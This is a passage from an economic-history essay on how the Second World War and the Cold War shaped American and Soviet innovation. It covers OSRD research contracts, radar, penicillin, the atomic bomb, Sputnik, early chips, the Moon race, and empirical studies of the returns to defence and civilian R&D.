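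A contract from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) described the problem in general terms, set a date for the final report and left the method to the researchers. OSRD could review a project and send a letter of intent within a week, so work usually began weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. It chose contractors for speed and quality rather than price. It also paid their overheads, which was new.

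Patents caused more trouble, because the committee at first kept the right to decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best people at cost, often for work close to their own business, and the government could then have licensed the results to a competitor. The committee gave way and wrote a new clause that let a company patent what it invented and gave the government a free licence for military use. OSRD kept the older clause for medicine, the large university laboratories and eventually atomic research.

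### Radar and penicillin

Scientists understood the physics of radar before the war but could not yet make radar work well at very high frequencies. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful microwaves. In November the Radiation Laboratory, named to disguise its purpose, opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with about 20 scientists. By January it was testing radar sets on the roof, and it eventually employed nearly 4,000 people.

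The scientists expected to hand working models to manufacturers, who would then mass-produce them. But few manufacturers had any experience with radar, and the hundreds of subcontractors they relied on had none. So companies sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about a device and draw up plans, then built and tested prototypes before setting up a production line. OSRD also sent scientists to the front, because soldiers who used a new device wrongly tended to conclude that it didn't work. By 1945 the armed forces had bought over $3 billion worth of radar, more than five times OSRD's entire spending.

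The main problem with penicillin was production. Alexander Fleming had described its effect on bacteria in 1929, and a team at Oxford purified it ten years later but could not make enough for proper trials. When Howard Florey of Oxford asked the Americans for help in 1941, OSRD backed both growing the mould in bulk and making the drug synthetically. A Department of Agriculture laboratory worked on getting more penicillin from the mould. OSRD persuaded four reluctant drug companies to work on production, largely at their own expense. It also passed information between them, got them waivers from antitrust rules and organised the clinical trials. The War Production Board then recruited 20 companies to build large plants. Monthly output rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later, enough to treat about 650,000 patients.

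The wartime effort to synthesize penicillin failed, and it may have delayed production by fermentation. Companies were allegedly slow to invest in fermentation plants that a cheap synthetic drug could have made worthless. This is a disadvantage of funding several approaches at once. The synthesis research did, however, help chemists develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

Both programmes started from British discoveries, which Britain shared as an ally. The Americans contributed mainly development and production on a huge scale.

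### Where the patents came from after the war

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) measured the long-run effects of wartime research, using all 2,254 OSRD contracts and more than 3,100 patented inventions matched to the full record of American patents. At the peak, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the share before the war and nearly twice the share at the height of the Cold War.

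They divide the country into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county. A cluster's exposure, *E*, is the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD research. For clusters with at least one such patent, they estimate

$$\ln P_{ict}=\beta_t\ln E_{ic}+\alpha_{ic}+\delta_t+\varepsilon_{ict}$$

where *P* is the number of patents in county *i*, field *c* and year *t*. The term α captures the cluster's usual level of patenting, δ captures changes that affect all clusters in a given year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β then measures how patenting in more exposed clusters changed relative to less exposed ones.

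Before 1940, clusters with and without patents from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) grew alike. Patenting in the exposed clusters surged during the war, fell back when it ended, and then grew faster than in the others for two decades. By 1970 the most exposed clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. Gross and Sampat also report that doubling a cluster's exposure was associated with 30 percent more patents by 1970. If they are reading a coefficient of 0.3 as 30 percent, this is slightly too high. The increase would be about 23 percent, since 2 to the power of 0.3 is about 1.23.

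Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT, is the extreme case. Its patenting in computers and communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back to about its prewar level. By 1965 it was more than ten times that level.

OSRD chose its projects for immediate military need, not for their commercial prospects after the war. The choice was still not random, but a bigger worry is that electronics might have boomed after the war anyway. The equation has no separate term for the national trend in each field, so the estimated effect of OSRD could reflect a general boom in electronics. Gross and Sampat partly address this by repeating the estimate within broad fields. Most of the effect is in electrical and electronic technology, where more exposed clusters still pulled ahead of less exposed ones.

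### Local clustering or continued public money

Gross and Sampat give several reasons not to attribute the clusters' postwar growth in patenting to Cold War military research spending, although the military kept spending heavily in many of the same places. Their results do not change when they control for the share of each cluster's postwar patents that the government funded, and OSRD had similar effects whether that share was high or low. The number of patents without government funding also grew about as fast as the number with it.

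Most of the growth came from organisations that had not worked for OSRD, and from patents that did not cite OSRD inventions, rather than from people continuing their wartime projects. Established local firms patented more, other firms moved in from different counties or fields, and new firms appeared. The biggest patent holder's share of each cluster's patents fell, and inventors cited their neighbours more often. Economists expect these patterns from agglomeration, in which firms benefit from being near skilled workers, suppliers and each other's ideas. The effect was about twice as large in places with a leading university.

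This is good evidence that the clusters did not need continued public research money, but weaker evidence that they did not need the government as a customer. A company that sold electronic parts to the air force but paid for its own research would count as privately funded. Gross and Sampat found that wartime equipment orders could not explain their results, but Cold War orders lasted much longer.

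The gains also came entirely from counties that were already in the top 5 percent for patenting in the 1930s. Nearly half of OSRD's money went to MIT, Harvard and the California Institute of Technology, according to an earlier version of the study, Gross and Sampat (2020), *America, Jump-started*. All three universities had people among OSRD's leaders. Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that such concentration slowed technological progress and limited who benefited from it. He was right that it limited who benefited, but nobody knows whether spreading the money more widely would have produced more inventions.

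### The national total

As with the radio and furniture patents in the first section, a comparison of clusters can't show whether the country as a whole invented more. Gross and Sampat say that their method measures the gap between clusters. They also find signs that some research simply moved to the clusters with more OSRD work, since those with only a little lost ground after the war. But related fields in the same county gained, which suggests spillovers as well.

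After the war, patenting in the quarter of technologies most exposed to wartime research grew over 50 percent more in the United States than in Britain and France. At the US patent office, the difference between American and foreign inventors was nearly 80 percent.

This test measures the direction of American invention, although Gross and Sampat present it as a test of the total. It still starts by comparing exposed with unexposed technologies within each country, so Americans could have produced the same result by filing more patents in electronics and fewer in everything else. Britain and France are also imperfect comparisons, because the war hurt both much more than it hurt the United States. There is strong evidence that wartime research turned American invention towards electronics and communications for at least 25 years, but it is still unknown whether it raised the total.

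### Did the war make factories more productive?

American factories produced enormous quantities of weapons, and many people have concluded that the war made them more efficient. The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the opposite. In Field (2025), *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, he compares 1941 with 1948. He treats 1941 as a peacetime year because barely 5 percent of American defence spending from 1940 to the end of the war had taken place by that December. He calculates the growth of productivity as

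$$a=y-0.3k-0.7n$$

where *y*, *k* and *n* are the growth rates of output, capital and hours worked. Manufacturing productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. By 1948 it was about 9 percent lower than in 1941. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would have been 24 percent higher. The fall during the war itself was steeper, at 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, according to Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*.

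The growth of capital is the easiest part of Field's estimate to question. In his figures, capital grew by 6.75 percent a year, partly because the government built so many munitions plants. If some of those plants stood idle in 1948, counting them would make industry look less productive than it was. But even with all government-owned plants excluded from both years, his figures imply that productivity fell by about 0.5 percent a year. The decline could therefore be much smaller than Field estimates, but idle government plants cannot explain all of it.

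Field's main explanation is that companies had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, and then switch back. They also faced shortages, which led them to hoard materials and to stop and start production. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes how Japan had cut off almost all of America's supply of natural rubber by April 1942. Factories learned to make weapons more cheaply, but Field argues that most of what they learned applied only to products the country soon stopped making.

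Between 1942 and 1945, hours worked and floor space at American aircraft plants both grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft they produced grew 3.5-fold. Economists have long explained such gains as learning by doing, but the government also gave more orders to plants that were already more productive. To isolate the effect of demand on productivity, Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, uses changes in military strategy. For example, after heavy losses among unescorted bombers in 1943, the air force wanted more fighters to protect them, regardless of how efficient any particular fighter plant was. He predicts demand for each plant from the number of aircraft of the same type that all other plants were making.

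He finds that 1 percent more demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was roughly twice as large in plants that were already using their buildings and machines most intensively. These plants could not easily add shifts, so they had to find better methods. They were more likely to adopt assembly lines and sent more work to outside workshops. Absenteeism also rose less in plants where employees were already working long hours.

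### How the findings fit together

Field and Ilzetzki can both be right. In this invented example, a factory makes an old bomber and then switches to a new one.

| Aircraft | Hours to build it | Hours per old-bomber equivalent, if the new one is worth two | Hours per old-bomber equivalent, if the new one is worth three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First old bomber | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Last old bomber | 40 | 40 | 40 |
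| First new bomber | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Last new bomber | 120 | 60 | 40 |

The factory improves steadily at building each model. But if a new bomber is worth two old ones, the factory is less productive at the end than it was just before the switch, and if a new bomber is worth three, productivity has only recovered. The real B-29 cost about three times as much as the older B-24. It flew farther and carried more, but nobody can say how many B-24s it was worth because there was no market for either. Field therefore relies on the comparison between two peacetime years.

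Ilzetzki's method also leaves out what Field thinks caused the damage. He compares plants with each other in the same month, so a shortage that slowed all of them equally would not affect his estimate. He compares each production line only with its own past, so the estimate also omits the disruption from switching to a different model.

It is still unclear how much of the learning lasted. Assembly lines and subcontracting were not specific to one bomber, and Ilzetzki finds that, among plants under pressure early in the war, those with more wartime production patented more in the following decade. However, his productivity data stop in 1945, so he cannot show that the productivity gains lasted.

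The patent results are partly compatible with Field's. OSRD paid for research, while Field measures the effect of turning a whole economy over to munitions. His comparison also ends in 1948, before patenting in the exposed clusters began to grow quickly. The war could easily have reduced productivity in the 1940s and still made the country better at electronics in the 1960s. The remaining dispute is over the causes of the long boom from 1948 to 1973. Field thinks most of its foundations were in place by 1941, while Gross and Sampat suggest that wartime research helps to explain it. Patent counts can't settle this because they don't measure how much an invention adds to output.

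### The race for the atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The American response was small for two years. Bush's committee took over the uranium work in 1940, but its leaders disagreed about whether the work had any military use. Encouraging results from British and American scientists changed their minds in 1941.

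After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American atomic bomb project moved much faster. In May 1942 the scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five possible ways of making the material for a bomb, before they knew whether any would work. The military pressed for speed because Germany was probably working on a bomb too, and even a short delay could be disastrous. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, thought in 1942 that the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

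OSRD spent $19 million on atomic research before it handed the work to the army's Manhattan Project in May 1943. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $2 billion, nearly four times OSRD's total spending, and at its peak it employed about 125,000 people. Most of the work was now large-scale industrial engineering, and more than 90 percent of the money went on building plants and producing uranium and plutonium.

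The American atomic bomb project had no close German rival. Early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and passed the research to a civilian council. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed it with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, but asked for only modest funds. Fewer than a hundred scientists worked on uranium, mostly on reactors, with about a thousandth of the American budget. They never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, as a team in Chicago had in December 1942. They also didn't know they were in a race. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, several of them at first refused to believe it.

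The American fear of a German atomic bomb was mistaken but reasonable in 1942. Germany had excellent physicists, a head start and control of the world's main source of heavy water, which is useful in reactors. Both sides kept their work secret, so the Americans had little evidence to correct their fears. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof. He got it in November 1944, when an American team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done.

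The project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the original reason for the work had gone. He left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, at the end of 1944. For most of the others, the war with Japan was reason enough to continue. As early as May 1943, the committee in charge had discussed a Japanese naval base as a possible first target. Politicians also had to justify the cost, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. Some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat later recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, but historians disagree about how much this mattered. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test.

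The Manhattan Project shows how much fear of a rival can speed up a technology, even when the rival is hardly trying, so it is a poor example of competition between two inventors. Scientists had published the discovery of fission in 1939, and somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually, but almost certainly not by 1945. The project's secrecy helped to start a real race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

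### Rivalry and total war

The 18 months before Pearl Harbor offer some evidence of how rivalry affects research without total war. The United States saw Germany as a serious threat but was not yet fighting it when Bush's committee invented the research contract, opened the Radiation Laboratory and started to fund work on uranium. By October 1941, 78 percent of the country's leading physicists had taken part in the committee's research. Fear of Germany was enough to create the institution and redirect the scientists, but the fighting brought far more money. Spending rose from $6.2 million in the year to mid-1941 to $142.5 million in the year to mid-1943. This period differs from most peacetime rivalries, however, because many of these scientists expected their country to join the war soon.

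The system of federal research contracts outlasted the war and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The navy, the new Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health took over many of OSRD's remaining contracts, and federal agencies still fund research in universities and companies and pay their overheads. This is probably the clearest example so far of a foreign threat changing how a country organises research.

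Total war gave OSRD advantages that a cold rivalry might not. Nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform, companies worked on penicillin partly out of patriotism, and Bush had an almost unlimited budget. Britain gave the United States its best secrets because it was fighting for survival.

The economic damage came mostly from total war. The United States spent roughly $300 billion on the war, and OSRD and the Manhattan Project together accounted for less than 1 percent of that. A country could pay for similar research without rationing rubber or converting its car factories to build bombers. But rearmament short of total war can also harm the economy. Field cites a study that found that higher defence spending during the Korea, Vietnam and Reagan build-ups reduced manufacturing productivity at first.

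Rapid progress was possible without a rival. American manufacturing productivity grew much faster from 1929 to 1941 than during the war, and for most of the earlier period Americans felt little threat from any great power.

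## The Cold War: Sputnik, the Moon race and defence research

The Cold War is a better test of how rivalry affects innovation than the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other for four decades without fighting directly, and both spent heavily on research. The most famous shock of this rivalry came on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik did little except send out a radio signal, but the rocket that carried it could have carried a nuclear warhead to an American city. Two months later the first American attempt, Vanguard, exploded on its launch pad on live television.

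### New agencies and a new law

President Dwight Eisenhower thought the public alarm was exaggerated, but within a year his government had two new agencies and Congress had passed a large education law.

In February 1958, in response to Sputnik, the Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run military space projects. Within about two years, ARPA had lost most of these projects to other agencies. It looked for other long-term work, and from 1962 it funded much of the country's early computer science. In 1969 it connected the first computers of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Sputnik thus led indirectly to the internet, which nobody was trying to build in 1958.

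The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 provided nearly a billion dollars over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. For years its sponsors had wanted federal money for education, but disputes over segregated schools, church schools and federal control had defeated earlier bills. After Sputnik they could present the same aim as a matter of defence. This shift is very close to Taylor's idea of creative insecurity.

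Historians at CSIS found that many of these reforms were in preparation before the launch, so Sputnik probably affected their timing and size more than their content. By contrast, it seems very unlikely that the United States would have sent people to the Moon in the 1960s without a rival. Eisenhower created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) in 1958 but did not want an all-out race. John F. Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. In November 1962 Kennedy privately told the head of NASA that he was not that interested in space, and that only beating the Soviets justified the cost.

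NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9 to 4.4 percent of federal spending, according to *Moonshot*, a draft study by the economists Kantor and Whalley (2023). NASA and its contractors employed 411,000 people in 1965, ten times as many as in 1960. During the space race, the United States spent just under 3 percent of its national income on research, and the government paid for about two-thirds of it, as Pethokoukis (2025) notes in *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks*. But by the mid-1970s, NASA's spending had fallen by more than half after inflation.

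### The missile gap

Americans also feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. In 1958 the US intelligence agencies thought it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. They had little evidence of what Soviet factories were making, so they estimated what the factories could make with a determined effort. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this overestimate by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 election campaign.

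The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, after a year of photographs from the first spy satellites, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and even that was probably too high. By then Kennedy had sped up work on the Minuteman missile and the Polaris submarine, and he kept expanding both programmes after the new estimate. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which examines the budget documents behind the large postwar changes in federal research funding, cites the missile gap as one reason defence research grew.

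Robert McNamara, the defence secretary since 1961, said in 1967 that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He added that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one.

As with the German atomic bomb, Americans made a huge effort to beat an opponent who was well behind, and secrecy kept them from finding that out. In both cases research spending depended on what leaders believed about the rival. This is a problem for theories such as Milner and Solstad's, in which the real balance of power determines how hard governments push technology.

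### The first customers for chips

Minuteman and the Apollo spacecraft both needed computers that were small, light and very reliable, so the two programmes became early customers for the integrated circuit, or chip, which puts several transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor had invented it independently in 1958 and 1959, without government contracts. The armed forces were paying other companies to shrink electronics by different methods, which had little success.

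Early chips replaced only a handful of separate parts and cost many times as much. The Computer History Museum's *1962* lists military and aerospace systems among the few products in which low weight and power consumption justified the price. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) describes early military and space purchases. In 1959 the navy agreed to pay Texas Instruments $1,000 each for 64 chips, but they arrived too late to use. In 1962 Fairchild took only days to deliver 100 chips, at $43.50 each, to the MIT laboratory designing Apollo's guidance computer. NASA accepted a design based on chips, although rival computer makers objected that nobody had proved them reliable.

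By Laws's account, Apollo used 60 percent of American chip production in 1963, and Fairchild could not keep up. Its engineers tried growing thin layers of silicon, a method called epitaxy that others had recently developed for transistors. The share of chips that worked rose more than 25-fold. The market changed quickly, according to figures from the economist John Tilton.

| Year | Average price of a chip | US production | Government share | Government purchases |
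|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | 85% | $35 million |
| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | 53% | $78 million |
| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37% | $115 million |

Apollo's share may have been below 60 percent. Its first generation of computers used about 200,000 chips over several years, while Tilton's figures imply that the industry made about 500,000 in 1963 alone. But there is little doubt that the government as a whole was almost the only customer at first. Minuteman II had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer by 1965. By then the computer company Burroughs was planning to buy 20 million chips of a new type, and the main suppliers had lost interest in Apollo's small and demanding orders.

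The government also funded 40 to 45 percent of the semiconductor industry's research between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, according to one estimate cited by the National Academies. Still, two companies had invented the chip independently, and computer makers would have wanted it as soon as it was cheap enough. Without the missile and Moon programmes, chips would probably have become cheap a few years later than they did. A delay of a few years is a large loss for a general-purpose technology, so getting cheap chips sooner may be the most valuable civilian result of the whole arms and space race, though nobody has measured it.

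### A test of the Moon race

Politicians who want a new research programme often call for another "moonshot", assuming that the first one made the country richer. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), the published version of the Moon race study, is the most direct test so far of how research spending driven by great-power rivalry affected the civilian economy.

Simply comparing places that won NASA contracts with places that did not would be misleading, because NASA was in a hurry and hired companies that were already good and might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA estimates of Soviet space technology to measure who was suited to space work, independently of NASA's choices. Soviet engineers chose technologies that spaceflight required and that Soviet industry could supply. The two countries hardly traded or shared knowledge, so these choices had little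 to do with which American industries were about to do well.

The economists took the scientific terms in the CIA estimates and measured how closely American patents from before 1958 matched them. A county's electronics industry would score highly, for instance, if its inventors had already patented antennas and orbital devices. An industry in a county counts as space-capable if its score was above the median. The data cover 19 manufacturing industries in 86 urban counties between 1947 and 1992. In simplified form, the equation is

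$$\ln Y_{ijt}=\beta\,H_{ij}S_jR_t+\gamma\,H_{ij}S_jA_t+\text{controls}+\varepsilon_{ijt}$$

where *Y* is, for example, employment in county *i*, industry *j* and year *t*. *H* is 1 for space-capable industries and 0 for others. *S* is 1 for transport equipment and electronics, the two sectors that received about 90 percent of NASA's manufacturing contracts. *R* is 1 during the space race, from 1959 to 1972, and *A* is 1 afterwards. The coefficients β and γ measure the effects in the two periods.

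This is a difference-in-differences estimate with one more subtraction. The growth rates in this example are invented.

| | Growth in space sectors | Growth in other sectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-capable before 1958 | 70% | 25% | 45 |
| Not space-capable | 30% | 20% | 10 |

Subtracting 25 from 70 leaves 45 points and removes any general boom in the places with the right skills. But in this example electronics was growing 10 points faster than other industries everywhere, so subtracting another 10 gives an estimated space race effect of 35 points.

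Industries positioned to benefit grew by 35 to 50 percent more than others in jobs, capital and value added (output minus the cost of materials). Kantor gave these figures in *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview. Other industries in the same counties did not gain, nor did neighbouring counties. The space industries became larger but not measurably more productive, and the effects were not much bigger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s.

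In the published study, Kantor and Whalley estimate a spending multiplier of about 0.3, so each dollar NASA spent added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University, where Kantor works, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the usual range for government spending. In the 2023 draft the multiplier was 1.6, about as high as for other local spending programmes. The draft calculation scaled value added up to total output, which also includes the cost of materials factories bought. This change is a reason not to rely heavily on any one multiplier, but in both versions Kantor and Whalley found no sign that productivity rose.

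A multiplier below one is possible because a company that sells NASA a dollar's worth of equipment may have given up other work to make it, or bought many of the parts elsewhere. Inventors also moved towards the space-capable counties, so some of the local growth could have come at the expense of other places. In the draft's estimates of the effects elsewhere, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

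The evidence against spillovers is weaker than the evidence on jobs, because the second subtraction removes any benefit that electronics factories everywhere received from the space race, such as cheap chips. Kantor and Whalley therefore also compared whole national industries, a less reliable method, and again found growth without higher productivity.

But the study measures productivity by revenue. Between 1962 and 1968 the average price of a chip fell by 95 percent. A factory that makes twenty times as many chips from the same inputs, and sells them at a twentieth of the price, earns the same revenue and looks no more productive. The study also leaves out NASA's spending at universities and in its own laboratories, as well as benefits outside manufacturing, such as satellite communications and weather forecasts. Kantor himself thinks the programme sped up and combined existing ideas but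 did not produce much new knowledge.

### Defence money and private research

During the Cold War the United States usually spent far more on military research than on space. Military research spending could lead companies to do more research of their own, which economists call crowding in. It could also lead them to do less, called crowding out, if public projects took the available engineers. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested for these effects with data on industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and on individual French firms.

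Governments may give research money to industries that are about to boom, so Moretti and colleagues predicted each industry's defence money from the national total and the industry's usual share. Suppose aerospace normally gets 30 percent of defence research money and textiles 0.1 percent. If the national total rises by $1 billion, the prediction is $300 million more for aerospace and $1 million more for textiles. The national total changes because of wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which have little to do with the prospects of either industry. If private research then grows more in aerospace than in textiles, the public money is the likely cause.

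Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that 10 percent more public research money led to 5 to 6 percent more private research. In an earlier version of their paper (2019), they calculated that about $3.0 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of additional private research. Companies in the same industry in other countries also did more research.

The effect on productivity was much smaller. American defence research rose by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the attacks of 11 September, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They warn that defence research may not be the best way to encourage innovation, since they did not compare it with other kinds of public research. Much of their evidence comes from after the Cold War, including most of the French data, which run from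 1980 to 2015.

### Returns to the whole country

Fieldhouse and Mertens study the whole country, the level at which claims about rivalry are usually made. They identified 257 large changes in research funding at five federal agencies since 1947 and set aside 46 that responded to short-run economic conditions. The rest were made for reasons such as responding to Sputnik, fighting cancer or developing a new weapon. They then tracked American productivity for 15 years after each change.

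They measure government research as a stock of capital, which grows with new spending and shrinks as old knowledge loses its value. When civilian funding raised this stock by 1 percent, business productivity hardly moved for several years and was about 0.2 percent higher after 15. Part of the rise came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the same years. Without that, the effect of the research itself was about 0.11 percent. Since government research capital was worth about 6 percent of national output, the return is

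$$\rho=\phi\,\frac{Y}{K}\approx\frac{0.11}{0.06}\approx1.8$$

where φ is the 0.11 percent effect, *Y* is output and *K* is government research capital. In other words, an extra dollar of research capital added about $1.80 to output every year, before depreciation. Across their different methods, the return on civilian research was between 140 and 210 percent.

The results for defence research are inconclusive. The estimates that correspond to the 0.11 figure run from −0.13 to 0.20, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero.

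### How the estimates fit together

The two studies of defence research disagree less than they seem to, because Moretti and colleagues' main finding is about how much research companies pay for, while Fieldhouse and Mertens' is about how productive the economy becomes. They partly agree on private research. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that an extra dollar of defence research capital went with up to 85 cents more private research capital after about five years, but that private research capital later fell below where it would otherwise have been. Defence research may therefore increase private research only temporarily.

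The productivity gain that Moretti and colleagues report is too small to detect in national data as noisy as these, and it may be an overestimate. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that countries tend to raise defence and civilian research spending together, so the estimated effect of defence money could include some of the effect of civilian money.

There are good reasons why defence research might do less for the rest of the economy. *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, Fieldhouse and Mertens's summary for the Dallas Fed, mentions secrecy and the emphasis on developing particular weapons. Up to 66 cents of each extra dollar of defence research funding goes to development, while up to 32 cents of each extra civilian dollar goes to basic research, which is easier for others to build on. However, defence research may simply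 take longer than 15 years to pay off, as ARPA's computer networks arguably did.

The findings on the Moon race are harder to reconcile. Fieldhouse and Mertens count NASA's research as civilian, although rivalry was the reason for the agency's growth. When they use only the changes in NASA's funding, they still find that national productivity rises by about 0.2 percent, but after a longer delay. Kantor and Whalley found no such gain. Both results could be right, because Kantor and Whalley's method would miss any benefits of space research that spread evenly across the country, went to services, or took the form of lower prices.

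The national result for NASA could also be partly a coincidence, because it depends heavily on one large rise in funding and one large fall. American productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, some years after Congress cut NASA's budget, but it also slowed in western Europe and Japan, which had no comparable space programme to cut. The finding for civilian research in general holds when NASA is excluded, but with much more uncertainty. Kantor and Whalley's comparison of similar industries is less vulnerable to such coincidences, but it covers less of the economy. The true return to the Moon programme probably lies between the two estimates, which are very far apart.

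The kind of research funded matters more to the claim about rivalry than the reason for funding it. Fear of the Soviet Union led Congress to fund open science and graduate fellowships as well as secret weapons. But the civilian research with high returns also includes medical research, which had little to do with the Soviet Union.

### The same rivalry in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union faced an opponent that was richer and usually ahead. It innovated very well in a few military fields and badly almost everywhere else, which suggests that foreign threats alone are not enough to make a country inventive across the board.

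The Soviet Union's successes were remarkable for a country that had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War. It tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States had a successful full-range test. It was the first to put a satellite, a man and a space station into orbit, and the first to land a probe on the Moon. Its rocket engines were so good that an American company bought the Russian RD-180 for its Atlas rockets in the 1990s.

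The Soviet Union lost the race to land people on the Moon. Its leaders did not commit to a landing until 1964, and its top rocket designers competed for money and refused to work together. The rocket for the landing failed in all four of its test flights.

The Soviet government also built whole towns for research. Competition with the United States prompted it to create these "science cities", according to an article by the economists Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia for CEPR, a network of economic researchers. *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2020), an early draft of their study, attributes the cities' locations largely to military and strategic considerations. The published study (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022) compares the science cities with places that were similar when the cities were founded. Today the science cities are more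 innovative and productive than those places, and they have more skilled workers, who earn higher salaries. Later differences in public funding do not explain the gap.

This closely resembles Gross and Sampat's finding about American wartime research clusters and has the same limitation, because the government moved scientists to the science cities from elsewhere. The comparison still suggests that a concentration of skilled people can outlast the rivalry, and even the state, that created it.

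Computing is the best example of the Soviet weakness because the country began quite well. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a working computer by 1951, and his BESM-6 of the late 1960s was a capable scientific machine. But ministries and institutes built many incompatible designs in small numbers, and around 1970 the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many computers as the United States. By then its government had decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s. Copying gave Soviet users access to a large stock of software, but it also meant they would always be some years behind.

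In 1962, seven years before the ARPANET, the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to manage the economy. The historian Benjamin Peters describes in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) how ministries that feared losing control of their information and budgets held the project back. In 1970 the leadership refused to fund the full plan. Soviet leaders were afraid of falling behind the United States, but that fear did not overcome the resistance inside the government.

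In ordinary Soviet factories, the planning system discouraged new methods, as the economist Joseph Berliner described in the 1970s. Suppose a manager earns a bonus for producing 100 machines a year. Installing a better process would stop the line for a month, so the factory would make only 92 and he would lose the bonus. The next year it could make 120, but the planners would raise his target to 120. Since he was certain to lose a bonus and any gain would be short-lived, it made sense for him to keep the old process.

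Soviet weapons factories differed from civilian ones because they had a powerful customer, the military. Military inspectors worked inside the plants and could reject anything that failed to meet the specification, while civilian buyers usually had to take what they got. Weapons plants also had first claim on good materials and engineers. By most Western estimates, the Soviet Union spent well over a tenth of its national income on the military in the 1970s, about twice the American share, which left less for civilian industry.

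The American and Soviet armed forces were both important early customers for chips, but American chip makers could also sell the same products to computer companies, and did so within a few years. American engineers could also leave to start or join new companies, while Soviet engineers could only move to another state institute. When Fairchild's managers disagreed in 1961 over how much to spend on chips, several of the engineers who had developed them left for new companies, some of which they started themselves. One of these was Signetics, the first company to make only chips.

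Comparing the Soviet Union with the United States does not isolate the effect of central planning. The Soviet Union was poorer from the beginning, had weaker allies, and could not legally buy much of the West's advanced technology. East and West Germany are a closer match, since they had been one country with one education system and stood on opposite sides of the same front line. East Germany spent heavily on its own chip industry in the 1980s, but its chips still cost many times the world price to make. By 1989 an East German worker produced perhaps a third as much as a West German one. But West Germany had American aid and open export markets as well as private companies, so even this comparison can't separate the effects of planning from those of isolation.

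## The Japanese challenge and the end of the Cold War, 1980 to 2005

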